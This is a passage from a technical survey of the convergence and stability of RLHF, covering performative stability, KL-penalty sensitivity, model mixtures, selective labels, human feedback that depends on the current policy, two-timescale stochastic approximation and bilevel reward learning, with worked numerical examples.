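π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β).

For two responses, the log-odds of giving A are therefore log(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) + u/β, where u is the reward gap. Differentiating gives

dπ(A)/du = π(A)(1 − π(A))/β,

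which reaches 1/(4β) when the policy gives both responses equally often. If raters compare the policy's response with a fixed one, and the features of A and B are one unit apart, ε is at least 1/(4β). With more responses, the average of any quantity changes with θ at a rate equal to its covariance with the features, divided by β.

| β | Largest sensitivity, 1/(4β) | Factor by which a reward gap of 1 changes the odds |
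|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.01 | 1.04 |
| 6.5 | 0.04 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 22,000 |
| 0.02 | 12.5 | 5 × 10²¹ |

The condition requires β to exceed 6.5 when L = 0.26 and 25 when L = 1. Reinforcement learning hardly changes the policy at such values of β. Even these bounds are too low when the compared responses change, because the gradient's dependence on the features grows with the length of θ. With λ = 0.01 that length can reach 100, which raises L to about 25 and lowers the limit on ε to 0.0004. The weaker theorem does not help either, because c₀ grows like 1/β².

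The policy is most sensitive to changes in reward near a tie (u = 0), where a small change can reverse which response it gives more often. If β = 0.02, the reference policy gives both responses equally often, and A's reward is higher by 0.5, then the policy gives A almost always, and the same small change has practically no effect.

Abrupt changes in the policy cause no harm if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with fixed weights θ⋆. Then θ⋆ is a best fit to every mix of pairs, so without a penalty it is stable for any β. Abrupt changes can cause harm when the reward model cannot fit the labels or when the labels change.

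In one example of a poor fit, a policy gives either a long response A or a short response B. Raters compare each with a fixed medium-length response, which they prefer with log-odds of 1. The reward model has one weight θ for length, with z = 1 for A and z = −1 for B. Fitting it to comparisons of A alone gives θ = −1, so the next policy writes short responses. Fitting it to comparisons of B alone gives θ = 1, so the policy returns to long ones. If β is small and the developer fully retrains the reward model in each round, this alternation never ends.

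Small reward updates do better here. If the reference policy gives A and B equally often, then π(A) = σ(2θ/β), and the average update is proportional to

0.731 − 0.462π(A) − σ(θ).

This decreases as θ rises and is zero only at θ = 0, the stable point. The average updates converge to that point with β = 0.02 if the constant step size is below about 0.17, whereas full retraining converges only if β exceeds about 0.92. But the stable model is useless because it scores all lengths equally, although raters prefer the medium length.

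Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, study full retraining of this kind, with repeated rounds of labelling, reward modelling and policy training. In an appendix, they connect it to a theorem by Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020). Under strong convexity, smoothness and low enough sensitivity, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point, and the distance to it shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. Wolf and colleagues argue that RLHF generally violates the sensitivity condition, because proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, can turn a small change in the reward model into a large change in the policy.

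Their brief argument does not estimate the sensitivity, but the formula above gives 1/(4β) = 2,500 at their default setting of β = 0.0001. A real PPO run stops before it reaches the exact optimum, so its response is probably less abrupt. Wolf and colleagues also say that a stable reward model would not be overoptimised, because retraining after the policy has optimised against it returns the same model. The length example shows that such a model can still predict poorly what raters like.

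### Mixtures of models

Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy in the length example always gives the response with the higher learned reward. If the policy also gives only one of the two responses when their rewards tie, no stable model exists. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) solves this problem by letting the developer choose models at random. The paper calls a probability distribution over models a performatively stable mixture if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. In the example, the developer could deploy θ = 0.01 half the time and θ = −0.01 the other half. Raters would then see long and short responses equally often, and the best single model for the combined data, θ = 0, would improve the average log-loss by only 0.002.

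For convex losses, such mixtures exist to any desired accuracy, however abruptly the data change with the model. Farina and Perdomo had already shown how to get one from any online algorithm whose average regret goes to zero, where regret is the excess loss compared with the best fixed model in hindsight. The developer saves every model from the run and deploys one of them at random. If the reward model is linear, projected reward updates with suitable step sizes meet the regret condition because they are a form of online gradient descent.

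The new algorithm needs fewer deployments. Each time it deploys a model θ, it estimates the average gradient at θ. By convexity, every model on one side of a plane through θ does no better than θ on the data from that deployment, so the algorithm searches the other side next. It then uses linear programming to assign probabilities to the deployed models. The algorithm needs about d log(1/g) deployments and on the order of d/g² samples, up to logarithmic factors, to find a mixture whose loss is within g of the best single model's. Farina and Perdomo prove that no algorithm can use substantially fewer deployments when g is below 1/d. For d = 4,096 features and g = 0.0001, the algorithm needs roughly 38,000 deployments, so it is practical only for reward models with few features.

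When feedback is weak enough that ε is at most μ/L, the developer can replace the mixture that the algorithm returns with a single model whose parameters are the mixture's average. This model is also stable to within g. This result includes the case ε = μ/L, which Li and Wai's theorem excludes. For stronger feedback, finding a single stable model can be PPAD-hard, which computer scientists regard as evidence that no efficient algorithm exists. The result on mixtures requires a convex loss. Farina and Perdomo construct a non-convex loss for which some single model beats every mixture by at least 1/4, so the guarantee does not extend to reward models with many trainable layers.

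Mixtures give a weaker guarantee in reinforcement learning if the deployed policy also changes how its environment behaves. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) calls a mixture of policies globally stable if no other policy would earn more in the environments that the mixture produces. Local stability rules out only first-order improvements, and an algorithm can reach it at a rate of 1/√T however the environment changes. But in one of Mandal's examples, a mixture is exactly locally stable while every mixture is far from globally stable. This can happen because the local measure weights each situation by how often the current policy meets it, and a better policy may depend on situations that the current one rarely reaches. The problem could arise in long conversations if users change how they reply to a new model, but not when there is only one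 prompt and one response, because no later situations exist.

### Labels only for selected cases

In many systems the model also determines which cases get a label. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, and a chat service gets ratings only for the responses it displays. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining on only the labelled cases can give the wrong model even if deployment does not change the population.

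In their example, every case has the label 1. The single feature x is −1 in 90% of cases and 1 in the rest. The predicted probability of a positive label is σ(θx), θ must lie between 0 and some bound B, and the system accepts a case if θx is at least 0. With all labels available, the best fit is θ = 0. If the system deploys any positive θ, it accepts only cases with x = 1, and the best fit to those is B, the allowed value farthest from 0. The failure depends on the model being unable to fit both groups at once. In reward learning, a filter that discards low-scoring responses before raters see them could have the same effect.

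The remedy is to give each unlabelled case a range of possible label probabilities and train on a smooth upper bound on the worst-case loss. If full retraining with all labels would shrink distances by a factor η < 1 per round, the robust version ends up within κ/(1 − η) of the stable point, where κ is the largest difference the missing labels can make in one round. The robust parameters may not settle at a single point within that distance.

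The bound is loose when the penalty is small. For a linear score with features of length at most 1, κ is at most the average width of the ranges, counting labelled cases as zero, divided by μ. If 10% of cases lack labels, the ranges are 0.1 wide and μ = 0.01, then κ can be as large as 1, and with η = 0.5 the guaranteed distance is 2. In a simulation of lending with 400 rounds of retraining, the robust model ended 0.21 from the stable point, closer than any other method that lacked the full labels. For that run, Valdrighi and colleagues supplied the true rate at which repayment probability changes with the features. A lender cannot estimate this rate from accepted cases alone, but can do so with a small random sample of cases it would otherwise reject. A developer who filters responses could likewise send raters a small random sample of the discarded ones.

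### Trainers who judge against current behaviour

People who score an agent's actions one at a time often judge them against the agent's earlier behaviour. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden cells. In the first two episodes the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third, every dog took the same acceptable route, which avoided the forbidden cells but included a detour. Participants scored each step from −50 to 50. Scores for the first step of that route averaged 9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after acceptable behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour.

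The group that had seen bad behaviour differed significantly from each of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Comparison with earlier behaviour explains only part of this pattern, because the acceptable dog had not got worse but still received the lowest average score. Participants may have lost patience with its repeated detour.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such scores with the advantage function,

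A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q is the expected future reward after action a in situation s, and V is its average over the actions the policy would take. As the policy adopts a good action, its advantage falls to zero, so praise for it fades. A mediocre action has a positive advantage while the policy is bad and a negative one once the policy is good.

Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), learns no reward model. It uses the trainer's score F directly to change the policy:

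θ(k+1) = θ(k) + α(k) F ∇log π(a | s).

If F equals the advantage on average, this is a policy-gradient update, and standard theory shows that such updates converge to a local optimum of expected reward. Subtracting V does not change the average update, because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1 and the average of ∇log π is therefore zero. Convergence therefore depends on trainers giving scores that match the advantage on average, although they must infer the policy from the agent's behaviour. In a robot demonstration, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, but the trainer was one of the researchers.

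*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens if trainers give other kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | Original COACH | E-COACH |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward of the action | Converges, but the policy can be suboptimal | Converges |
| 1 if the action matches the trainer's target policy, otherwise 0 | Converges, but the policy can be suboptimal | Converges |
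| Advantage | Should converge, by the 2017 argument | Converges |

The original COACH algorithm can fail because it ignores the discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. In one example, going right is worth about 10, while going left is worth about 14 when γ = 1 but only about 4 when γ = 0. Going right is better when γ is below 0.6, but COACH still favors going left because it behaves as if γ were 1. E-COACH multiplies the update at step t of an episode by γ^t, which makes its expected update match that of REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient algorithm.

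Convergence here means reaching a local optimum or a saddle point. Shah and colleagues assume that the policy stays fixed during each episode and that the trainer gives one kind of feedback consistently. If an episode consists of a single response, t is always 0 and the discount factor has no effect, so their correction matters mainly for tasks with several steps.

A reward model trained on such scores would have a problem that COACH avoids. COACH uses each score once, for the policy that prompted it, whereas a reward model pools scores from different periods and would treat 9.8 and −18.3 for the same step as conflicting evidence about its value. Pairwise comparisons remove this dependence if the rater holds both responses to the same standard, because

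[Q(s, a) − V(s)] − [Q(s, a′) − V(s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′).

Only the shared standard V cancels. In a task with several steps, Q still depends on what the policy does next, so the answer to the same comparison can change when the policy changes.

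## Updating reward and policy at two speeds

The sensitivity figures for small β assumed that the policy reaches its optimum after every reward update. In practice developers train the policy in small steps too, so it lags behind the reward model, and raters compare responses that suit an earlier reward. Let ψ be the policy's parameters. For a single prompt, the two updates are

θ(k+1) = θ(k) + α_θ(k) [(y − σ(z·θ(k))) z − λθ(k)],

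ψ(k+1) = ψ(k) + α_ψ(k) [r(a) − β log(π(a)/π_ref(a))] ∇log π(a).

Here π(a) is the probability that the current policy generates response a, and r(a) is the reward for a under θ(k). The second line follows the gradient of expected reward minus the KL penalty.

Stacking θ and ψ into one vector would turn this into a single recursion, but the usual convergence proof then requires the joint mean field to pull the whole vector towards the solution. Chandak (2025), in *O(1/k) Finite-Time Bound for Non-Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, explains why this does not follow in general from good behaviour of each part. A small example shows what can go wrong. Take two numbers v and w with

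dv/dt = 2w − v, dw/dt = r(w − v),

where r is the speed of w relative to v. If v is much faster, it settles at 2w, which turns the second equation into dw/dt = −rw, and both numbers go to zero. At equal speeds (r = 1) they circle the origin forever, and for r > 1 they grow without bound. The mean fields have the same zero in all three cases, so only the relative speed determines whether the updates converge.

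### Freezing the slow variable

A two-timescale method makes one of the updates slower and slower relative to the other. Let v be the fast variable, w the slow one, and S the state of the data source:

v(k+1) = v(k) + α(k) H(v(k), w(k), S(k+1)),

w(k+1) = w(k) + δ(k) G(v(k), w(k), S(k+1)), with δ(k)/α(k) → 0.

Over any stretch in which the fast steps add up to T, the slow steps add up to at most T times the largest ratio δ(k)/α(k) in that stretch. This goes to zero, so w hardly moves while v settles. With h and g as the averages of H and G over the long-run distribution of S, the fast variable follows

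dv/dt = h(v, w), with w held fixed.

Suppose its solutions converge to an equilibrium v*(w). On the slower scale, v has always nearly arrived there, so the slow variable follows

dw/dt = g(v*(w), w).

The method replaces a nested loop, in which the inner algorithm runs almost to convergence before each outer step. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2022), in *A Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Optimization Framework with Applications in Control and Reinforcement Learning*, say that nested loops tend to need many samples in practice. If the outer variable also influences the data, each outer step also requires waiting for the Markov chain to settle.

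The two step sizes can take a long time to separate. With α(k) = k^(−2/3) and δ(k) = 1/k, the ratio δ(k)/α(k) is 0.037 after 20,000 updates and 0.01 after a million. Karmakar also gives the pair 1/k and 1/(1 + k log k), whose ratio is still 0.07 after a million updates.

### Which variable should be fast

If the policy updates faster than the reward model, v*(w) is the optimal policy for the current reward model, and the slow equation describes a reward model learning from comparisons that this policy generates. The equilibria of the slow equation are performatively stable points. This corresponds to training the policy thoroughly against a slowly changing reward model.

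If the reward model updates faster than the policy, v*(w) is the best fit to labels on the current policy's responses, and the slow equation describes a policy improving against that fit, as if the reward model were refitted before each small policy change. When the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with fixed weights θ⋆, the policy always gives enough coverage, and there is no L2 penalty, the best fit is θ⋆ for every policy, so the slow equation is gradient ascent on the true objective. When the reward model cannot fit the labels, the best fit changes with the policy. The policy update does not account for this change, so it is not guaranteed to increase any fixed objective.

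Both orders have the same resting points, because both mean fields must be zero there, but they may reach different ones from the same start. Suppose raters compare A with B and come to prefer whichever response they see more often, so that their log-odds of choosing A are 2π(A) − 1. Let β = 0.1, and let the reference policy give both responses equally often. The reward gap starts at 0.5 in favour of A, and the policy starts by giving A 10% of the time.

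- With a fast policy, π(A) rises to σ(0.5/0.1) = 0.993 before the reward model changes much. Raters now choose A with log-odds of 0.99, the reward gap rises towards 1, and the system settles on A.
- With a fast reward model, the gap falls to 2 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.8 before the policy changes much. The policy then gives A even less often, and the system settles on B.

The initial reward model decides the outcome in the first order and the initial policy in the second.

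The orders also differ in how closely the fast variable can follow the slow one. If each update closes a fraction μα(k) of the gap between v and v*(w), and v*(w) moves L times as far as w, then v trails its target by about L/(μα(k)) times the distance w moves per update. In the earlier example, the policy gives either a long or a short response, which raters compare with a medium-length one. Let β = 0.02, and let p be the log-odds of a long response. The natural policy gradient, which adjusts for how strongly each parameter affects the policy, changes p in proportion to 2θ − βp.

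| Fast variable | Its equilibrium | L | μ | L/μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | p = 2θ/β | 100 | 0.02 | 5,000 |
| Reward model | Best fit θ for the current p | At most 0.46 | About 0.25 near the solution | About 1.8 |

Multiplying the policy's step by 50 would compensate for its weak pull, but the factor L = 100 would remain.

Updating the reward model faster than the policy also stops the endless alternation between long and short responses that occurred in this example when both models were fully retrained. If the policy gives long responses 95% of the time, the best fit is θ = −0.89. The policy then becomes slightly less likely to give long responses, and the reward model adjusts. This continues until the policy gives an even mix of long and short responses and θ = 0, which is again a stable but useless reward model.

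Updating the reward model faster than the policy takes many labels, because the policy makes little progress per comparison. If the policy updates faster, it can train on many unlabeled responses, since the reward model scores them.

### Stability without projection

Stability is harder to prove for two coupled updates, because either could drive the other to infinity. Before 2026, proofs of stability for two-timescale methods covered independent noise, or Markov noise in a compact space with no influence of the fast variable on the slow one. Other work kept the parameters bounded by projection. Mahadevan and colleagues gave the first proof of stability and almost-sure convergence for coupled updates with Markov noise and no projection. They assume the following:

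- The Markov chain S has a unique stationary distribution, which does not depend on v or w.
- Both step sizes decrease gradually to zero and have infinite sums, and δ(k)/α(k) goes to zero. Steps proportional to k^(−a) and k^(−b) with 1/2 < a < b ≤ 1 qualify.
- H and G are Lipschitz in v and w. The constant may vary with the state of the chain if its average is finite.
- As c grows, H(cv, cw, s)/c and G(cv, cw, s)/c approach limits, and the difference from each limit is a function of c multiplied by a function of v, w and s.
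- The fast equation has a single globally attracting equilibrium v*(w), which is Lipschitz in w, and the slow equation has a single globally attracting equilibrium w*. The equations built from the limits for large c have such equilibria too, and the slow one is at zero.
- Averages along the chain converge quickly enough that the accumulated deviations, multiplied by either step size, go to zero.

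The state space may be unbounded and uncountable. Under these conditions, v(k) − v*(w(k)) goes to zero with probability one, and (v(k), w(k)) converges to (v*(w*), w*).

The central lemma bounds the fast variable by the largest slow value so far:

‖v(k)‖ ≤ K (1 + max over i ≤ k of ‖w(i)‖),

where K is finite but can differ between runs. Earlier proofs bounded v(k) by the current w(k), a stronger statement that Mahadevan and colleagues could not establish in this setting. The current value can be a poor guide, because w may have been large and then shrunk before v had time to follow.

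The proof of the lemma divides the run into stretches of roughly equal fast time and rescales the variables at the start of each stretch by the largest size recorded at the start of any stretch so far. If the variables grow without bound, the rescaled path approaches a solution of the limiting fast equation with w fixed. The equilibrium of that equation is proportional to the size of w, so whenever v is much larger than w, v moves back toward the equilibrium and the total size cannot grow over the stretch. Within a stretch, v can grow by at most a constant factor.

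A similar argument works on the slow scale. The rescaled v stays close to its equilibrium there, and w moves towards zero under the limiting slow equation, which contradicts unlimited growth.

Two of the assumptions are a problem for reward learning. One is the condition on large c, which also excluded the logistic update from Liu and colleagues' theorem. This condition matters less if a developer can bound both variables another way, as the L2 penalty does for θ, because the convergence half of the proof uses boundedness but not rescaling.

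The first assumption is a more serious limitation. In online RLHF the policy generates the responses, so the distribution of S depends on ψ. Mahadevan and colleagues apply their theorem to an algorithm that estimates the value of one policy from data generated by a different, fixed policy. A developer could do something similar by sampling every response from the reference policy and weighting each update by π(a)/π_ref(a). But if the current policy nearly always gives a response that the reference policy gives with probability 0.0001, that response has a weight of almost 10,000 and appears about once in 10,000 samples.

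### When the learner influences the chain

*Two Timescale Stochastic Approximation with Controlled Markov Noise* (Karmakar and Bhatnagar, 2015) covers a case that Mahadevan and colleagues exclude. Each update has its own Markov chain, whose transition probabilities may depend continuously on both variables and on a further control process, such as a manager who assigns raters to tasks. The states must lie in a compact space, a condition that any finite set of raters, moods and responses meets.

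The chain can also have several stationary distributions. The mean field at a given (v, w) is then a set of possible directions, one for each stationary distribution, and the differential equation becomes a differential inclusion, which requires dv/dt to lie in that set. This happens if the stream never switches between the earlier pair of raters, who choose the longer response 80% and 40% of the time. Every mixture of the two is then a stationary distribution, so the set contains p − σ(u) for every p between 0.4 and 0.8. The inclusion shows only that the reward gap u ends up between −0.41 and 1.39.

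Karmakar and Bhatnagar's more general theorem assumes that the parameters stay bounded, so it applies only to stable runs. Mahadevan and colleagues prove stability, but only for a chain that the learner cannot influence.

Projection is one way to combine controlled noise with bounded parameters. *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Borkar and Moulines, 2026) confines the slow variable to a bounded region with flat sides, such as a box. It allows a finite Markov chain to depend on the slow variable but not the fast one. The theorem therefore fits a slow policy that generates the responses and a fast reward model that learns from them, but it does not apply if the policy is fast.

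The transition probabilities must also change smoothly with w, and the chain must reach some reference state within a bounded expected time for every w. For fixed w, a full averaged fast update must shrink the distance between any two values of v by a fixed factor, as the penalised reward update does after suitable scaling. The fast variable must stay bounded, which a developer can ensure by projecting it too.

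The slow equation needs a Lyapunov function, a measure of error that never increases along solutions and falls by a definite amount over each fixed time interval. When the reward model fits the labels correctly, a natural candidate is the gap between the policy's objective value and the best achievable value, but the developer would have to prove that this gap shrinks fast enough.

If it falls by a fixed fraction per stretch, both the distance from v to v*(w) and the Lyapunov error decrease almost as fast as k^(−1/3) in almost every run. In an actor–critic algorithm, which trains a policy together with an estimate of its value, the policy's shortfall decreases like log(k)/k. This faster rate relies on the optimum lying on the boundary of the box, with the mean field pointing outwards. A KL penalty usually puts the optimum in the interior, because it keeps every response's probability positive.

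### Rates and the noise they assume

The squared error of the fast variable has two main parts. Its own noise contributes about α(k), and its lag behind the moving target contributes about (δ(k)/α(k))². Chandak, Haque and Bambos (2025), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation with Arbitrary Norm Contractions*, prove that the mean squared errors of both variables are at most of order

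α(k) + δ(k)²/α(k)².

For α(k) proportional to k^(−a) and δ(k) to 1/k, this is k^(−a) + k^(−2(1−a)). The two terms are equal at a = 2/3, which gives the best rate, k^(−2/3). The noise may come from both martingale differences and a finite Markov chain that the learner does not influence. If the slow update has no noise of its own, as when w is a running average of v, step sizes proportional to 1/k for both variables give a rate of 1/k.

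The same paper also states almost-sure convergence, but Mahadevan and colleagues reject that result because its proof uses a bound on the mean square to conclude that a run stays bounded. Their counterexample is a sequence whose nth term is √n with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. Its mean square is always 1, but if the terms are independent, almost every run is unbounded. The objection does not affect the mean-square rate.

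Chandak improved the rate under martingale-difference noise. The proof analyses w − U instead of w, where U is a running average of the slow update's noise, U(k+1) = (1 − δ(k))U(k) + δ(k) × noise. The variance of U is of order δ(k), so the remaining disturbance shrinks over time instead of staying constant. The squared error is then of order k^(−a) for any a between 1/2 and 1. If both steps are proportional to 1/k, the squared error is of order 1/k, but the ratio of the steps must be below a problem-dependent limit that a developer would rarely know. Chandak argues that the results extend to Markov noise with different constants, but only outlines the proof.

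All these rates depend on the assumption that the slow equation pulls any two values of w closer together, which often fails for policy objectives. Zeng and colleagues derive rates for several kinds of objective when the slow variable influences the Markov chain.

| Objective for the slow variable | What shrinks | Rate | Updates needed for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | Squared distance to the optimum | k^(−2/3) | 32 times as many |
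| Polyak–Łojasiewicz (the squared gradient is at least proportional to the excess loss) | Excess loss | k^(−2/3) | 32 times as many |
| Convex | Excess loss of averaged parameters | k^(−1/4) | 10,000 times as many |
| Non-convex | Smallest expected squared gradient so far | k^(−2/5) | 316 times as many |

The convergence guarantees require the slow update to be bounded for every value of the fast variable. A linear reward with unbounded weights violates this condition, so a developer would have to clip the rewards or bound the weights. At its equilibrium, the fast variable must also give an unbiased gradient of a fixed objective, which again requires a reward model that fits the labels.

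### The phase transition

Chandak left open whether the slow variable can reach a rate of 1/k while the fast steps shrink more slowly than 1/k. For linear mean fields it can. Sarkar and Aggarwal (2026), in *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, show that the answer depends on how smoothly the slow update responds to errors in the fast variable. Near the solution, let V = v − v*(w) be the fast error and W = w − w* the slow error. Their model is

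V(k+1) = (I − α(k)A)V(k) + α(k)ξ(k+1),

W(k+1) = (I − δ(k)B)W(k) + δ(k)[CV(k) + R(V(k)) + ζ(k+1)],

where A, B and C are fixed matrices, ξ and ζ are martingale-difference noise, and the nonlinear remainder R satisfies ‖R(V)‖ ≤ M‖V‖^(1+ρ) for some constant M and some ρ between 0 and 1. A second-order Taylor remainder has ρ = 1, while a kink at the solution, such as |V|, has ρ = 0. With α(k) proportional to k^(−a) and δ(k) to 1/k, and a strong enough pull on W,

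E‖W(k)‖² ≤ C′ (k^(−1) + k^(−a(1+ρ))) for some constant C′,

so the rate is k^(−min(1, a(1+ρ))).

The effect of the linear term CV on W mostly averages out, because the first equation makes AV(k) equal to fresh noise plus the difference (V(k) − V(k+1))/α(k), and these differences nearly cancel when summed. The remainder, however, need not average to zero. The fast error has a typical size of k^(−a/2), so a remainder such as |V|^(1+ρ) pushes W in one direction with a strength of about k^(−a(1+ρ)/2). Squaring this gives the second term in the bound.

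For a = 2/3 the threshold is ρ = 1/a − 1 = 1/2. The last column leaves out constants.

| ρ | Rate of the squared slow error | Value at k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | k^(−2/3) | 0.0001 |
| 1/4 | k^(−5/6) | 0.00001 |
| 1/2 | k^(−1) | 0.000001 |
| 1 | k^(−1) | 0.000001 |

A matching lower bound shows that a better analysis of the same update cannot improve the rate for every problem in this class. Sarkar and Aggarwal prove the bound using Gaussian noise and a remainder equal to a positive constant times |V|^(1+ρ). The update can still converge faster on particular problems, for example when positive and negative errors cancel.

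Logistic reward models and softmax policies have smooth mean fields, so ρ = 1 and the rate is 1/k for every a above 1/2. The slower rates matter if the mean field has a kink at the solution, which can happen when a developer clips rewards at a threshold.

Sarkar and Aggarwal remove the slower term by adding a third variable that tracks the average of R(V(k)) and subtracting it from the slow update. Its step sizes are proportional to k^(−c) and lie between the fast and slow step sizes. For a = 2/3 and ρ = 0, c must lie between 2/3 and 5/6. The squared slow error then falls like 1/k for every ρ. However, the method needs to observe R(V(k)), which in a real problem depends on the unknown equilibrium v*(w). They prove that the correction works only in the local model. The uncorrected rate also holds for general nonlinear updates that stay close to the solution and satisfy certain error bounds.

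The results rest on different noise, and only some let the learner influence its data.

| Result | Noise | What influences the chain | Why the parameters stay bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahadevan and colleagues | Markov | Neither variable | Proof |
| Karmakar and Bhatnagar | Controlled Markov and martingale-difference | Both variables | Assumption |
| Singh and colleagues | Controlled Markov and martingale-difference | The slow variable | Projection; for the fast variable, projection or assumption |
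| Zeng and colleagues | Controlled Markov | The slow variable | No guarantee; only the size of each slow update is limited |
| Chandak and colleagues | Markov and martingale-difference | Neither variable | Proof, in mean square only |
| Chandak | Martingale-difference | No chain | Proof, in mean square only |
| Sarkar and Aggarwal | Martingale-difference | No chain | Stable linear model |

### Constant steps at two speeds

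Developers who keep both step sizes constant, for example to follow drifting preferences, lose exact convergence in both variables. Lamouri, Baudry and Gast (2026), in *The Bias of Nonlinear Two-Time-scale Stochastic Approximation under Constant Step-Sizes*, study this case with a finite Markov chain that both variables may influence. They assume that the parameters stay in a compact set. Once the influence of the starting point has faded, the mean squared errors and the average errors of both variables are at most of order

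α + δ²/α².

This order is the best possible when δ is at most α^(3/2), where the bound reduces to α. For α = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, both terms are 0.01. Reducing δ to 0.0001 shrinks the second term to 0.0001 but leaves the first unchanged, so even smaller slow steps bring almost no further improvement. Reducing the error further then requires a smaller fast step as well.

With linear updates, the mean squared error of the slow variable is of order δ + α², or 0.0011 at the original step sizes, compared with 0.02 for the general bound. The extra error in the nonlinear case has the same source as the phase transition. A fast variable with constant steps keeps fluctuating by about √α, and a kink in the slow update turns these fluctuations into a bias of the same order, which adds a term of order α to the mean squared error. A noisy reward model therefore causes errors in a slow policy, however small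 the policy's steps are.

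## Proofs for learning reward and policy jointly

Reward updates, whether fast or slow, leave out how the reward model affects future comparisons. Bilevel reinforcement learning includes this effect in the objective. Several papers since 2024 have proved that it converges, under different assumptions about where the comparisons and labels come from.

### The bilevel problem

A bilevel problem nests one optimisation inside another. The inner problem trains the policy for a given reward model:

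ψ*(θ) = argmax over ψ of J(θ, ψ).

Here J is the expected reward, usually minus a penalty of weight β that keeps the policy random or close to a reference policy. The outer problem looks for the reward model that best predicts raters' choices between trajectories from this policy. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as the successive tokens of a response. Let ξ be a pair of trajectories from policy ψ, y the rater's choice and ℓ the log-loss. The outer problem is to minimise

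Φ(θ) = f(θ, ψ*(θ)), where f(θ, ψ) = E[ℓ(θ; ξ, y)].

Because θ affects both the predictions and the policy, the chain rule gives two terms:

∇Φ(θ) = ∇_θ f + (∂ψ*/∂θ)ᵀ ∇_ψ f.

The direct term, ∇_θ f, is the usual gradient on the current comparisons. The other is the policy-response term. To find ∇_ψ f, write f as a sum over pairs, Σ P_ψ(ξ) E[ℓ | ξ]. The gradient of P_ψ is P_ψ times the gradient of its logarithm, so

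∇_ψ f = E[ℓ(θ; ξ, y) ∇_ψ log P_ψ(ξ)].

The response term therefore favours reward models whose policies generate pairs with a low loss. Ordinary RLHF leaves this term out. The term is zero when the set of comparisons is fixed, but online RLHF collects new comparisons and still updates the reward model using only the direct term. The direct term is zero at a performatively stable point, and the full gradient is zero at a performatively optimal one.

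A single prompt with two responses, A and B, shows the difference. Let u be A's learned reward minus B's, and suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with a true gap of 2. If β = 1 and the reference policy gives both responses equally often, the policy gives A with probability p = σ(u). Two independent draws differ with probability 2p(1 − p). When they match, the rater compares a response with itself, and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693.

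At u = 2, the average loss on a mixed pair is 0.365 and the direct term is zero. A larger gap would make mixed pairs rarer, and these are the pairs the model predicts better than chance, so the response term is positive, about 0.052, and gradient descent lowers the gap. The two terms cancel at u = 1.08, the minimum of Φ. Without the response term, reward updates would converge to u = 2.

### Estimating the policy's response

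The difficult factor is ∂ψ*/∂θ. The gradient ∇_ψ J is zero at the inner optimum for every θ, and differentiating this condition gives

∂ψ*/∂θ = −(∇²_ψψ J)⁻¹ ∇²_ψθ J.

PARL, an algorithm by Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2024), uses this formula. The Hessian ∇²_ψψ J has as many rows and columns as the policy has parameters, so inverting it is impractical for a large language model. According to *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026), PARL's convergence proof also assumes access to the derivatives it needs, so it does not count the samples needed to estimate them.

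A penalty avoids the Hessian. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, let the policy fall slightly short of the inner optimum π* and charge it for the shortfall. For a small weight w, they find the policy π_w that minimises

f(θ, π) + (1/w)[J(θ, π*) − J(θ, π)].

This policy gives up a little reward in exchange for a lower outer loss. The gradient of the minimum with respect to θ is

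∇_θ f(θ, π_w) + (1/w)[∇_θ J(θ, π*) − ∇_θ J(θ, π_w)],

which contains only first derivatives and differs from ∇Φ by an amount proportional to w. In the example at u = 2 with w = 0.1, π* gives A 88.08% of the time and π_w gives it 87.55% of the time. The difference divided by w is 0.053, close to the exact response term.

Dividing by w also magnifies sampling noise. If the two policies are sampled independently, getting a standard error of 0.01 in this estimate takes about 210,000 samples from each, and about 100 times as many with w = 0.01. Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal reduce the noise by using the same trajectories for both policies, weighted by their relative probabilities. The noise then shrinks with the difference between the policies, and in the example four samples give the same precision.

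The shared trajectories account for most of the improvement in their rate. *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analysed an earlier penalty method whose squared bias is of order w² and whose sampling error is of order 1/(w²n) for n samples. Reducing both to ε requires w² of about ε and n of about ε^(−2). The method also needs ε^(−1) outer updates, so it uses ε^(−3) samples in total. When the sampling error no longer depends on w, the total falls to ε^(−2), up to logarithmic factors.

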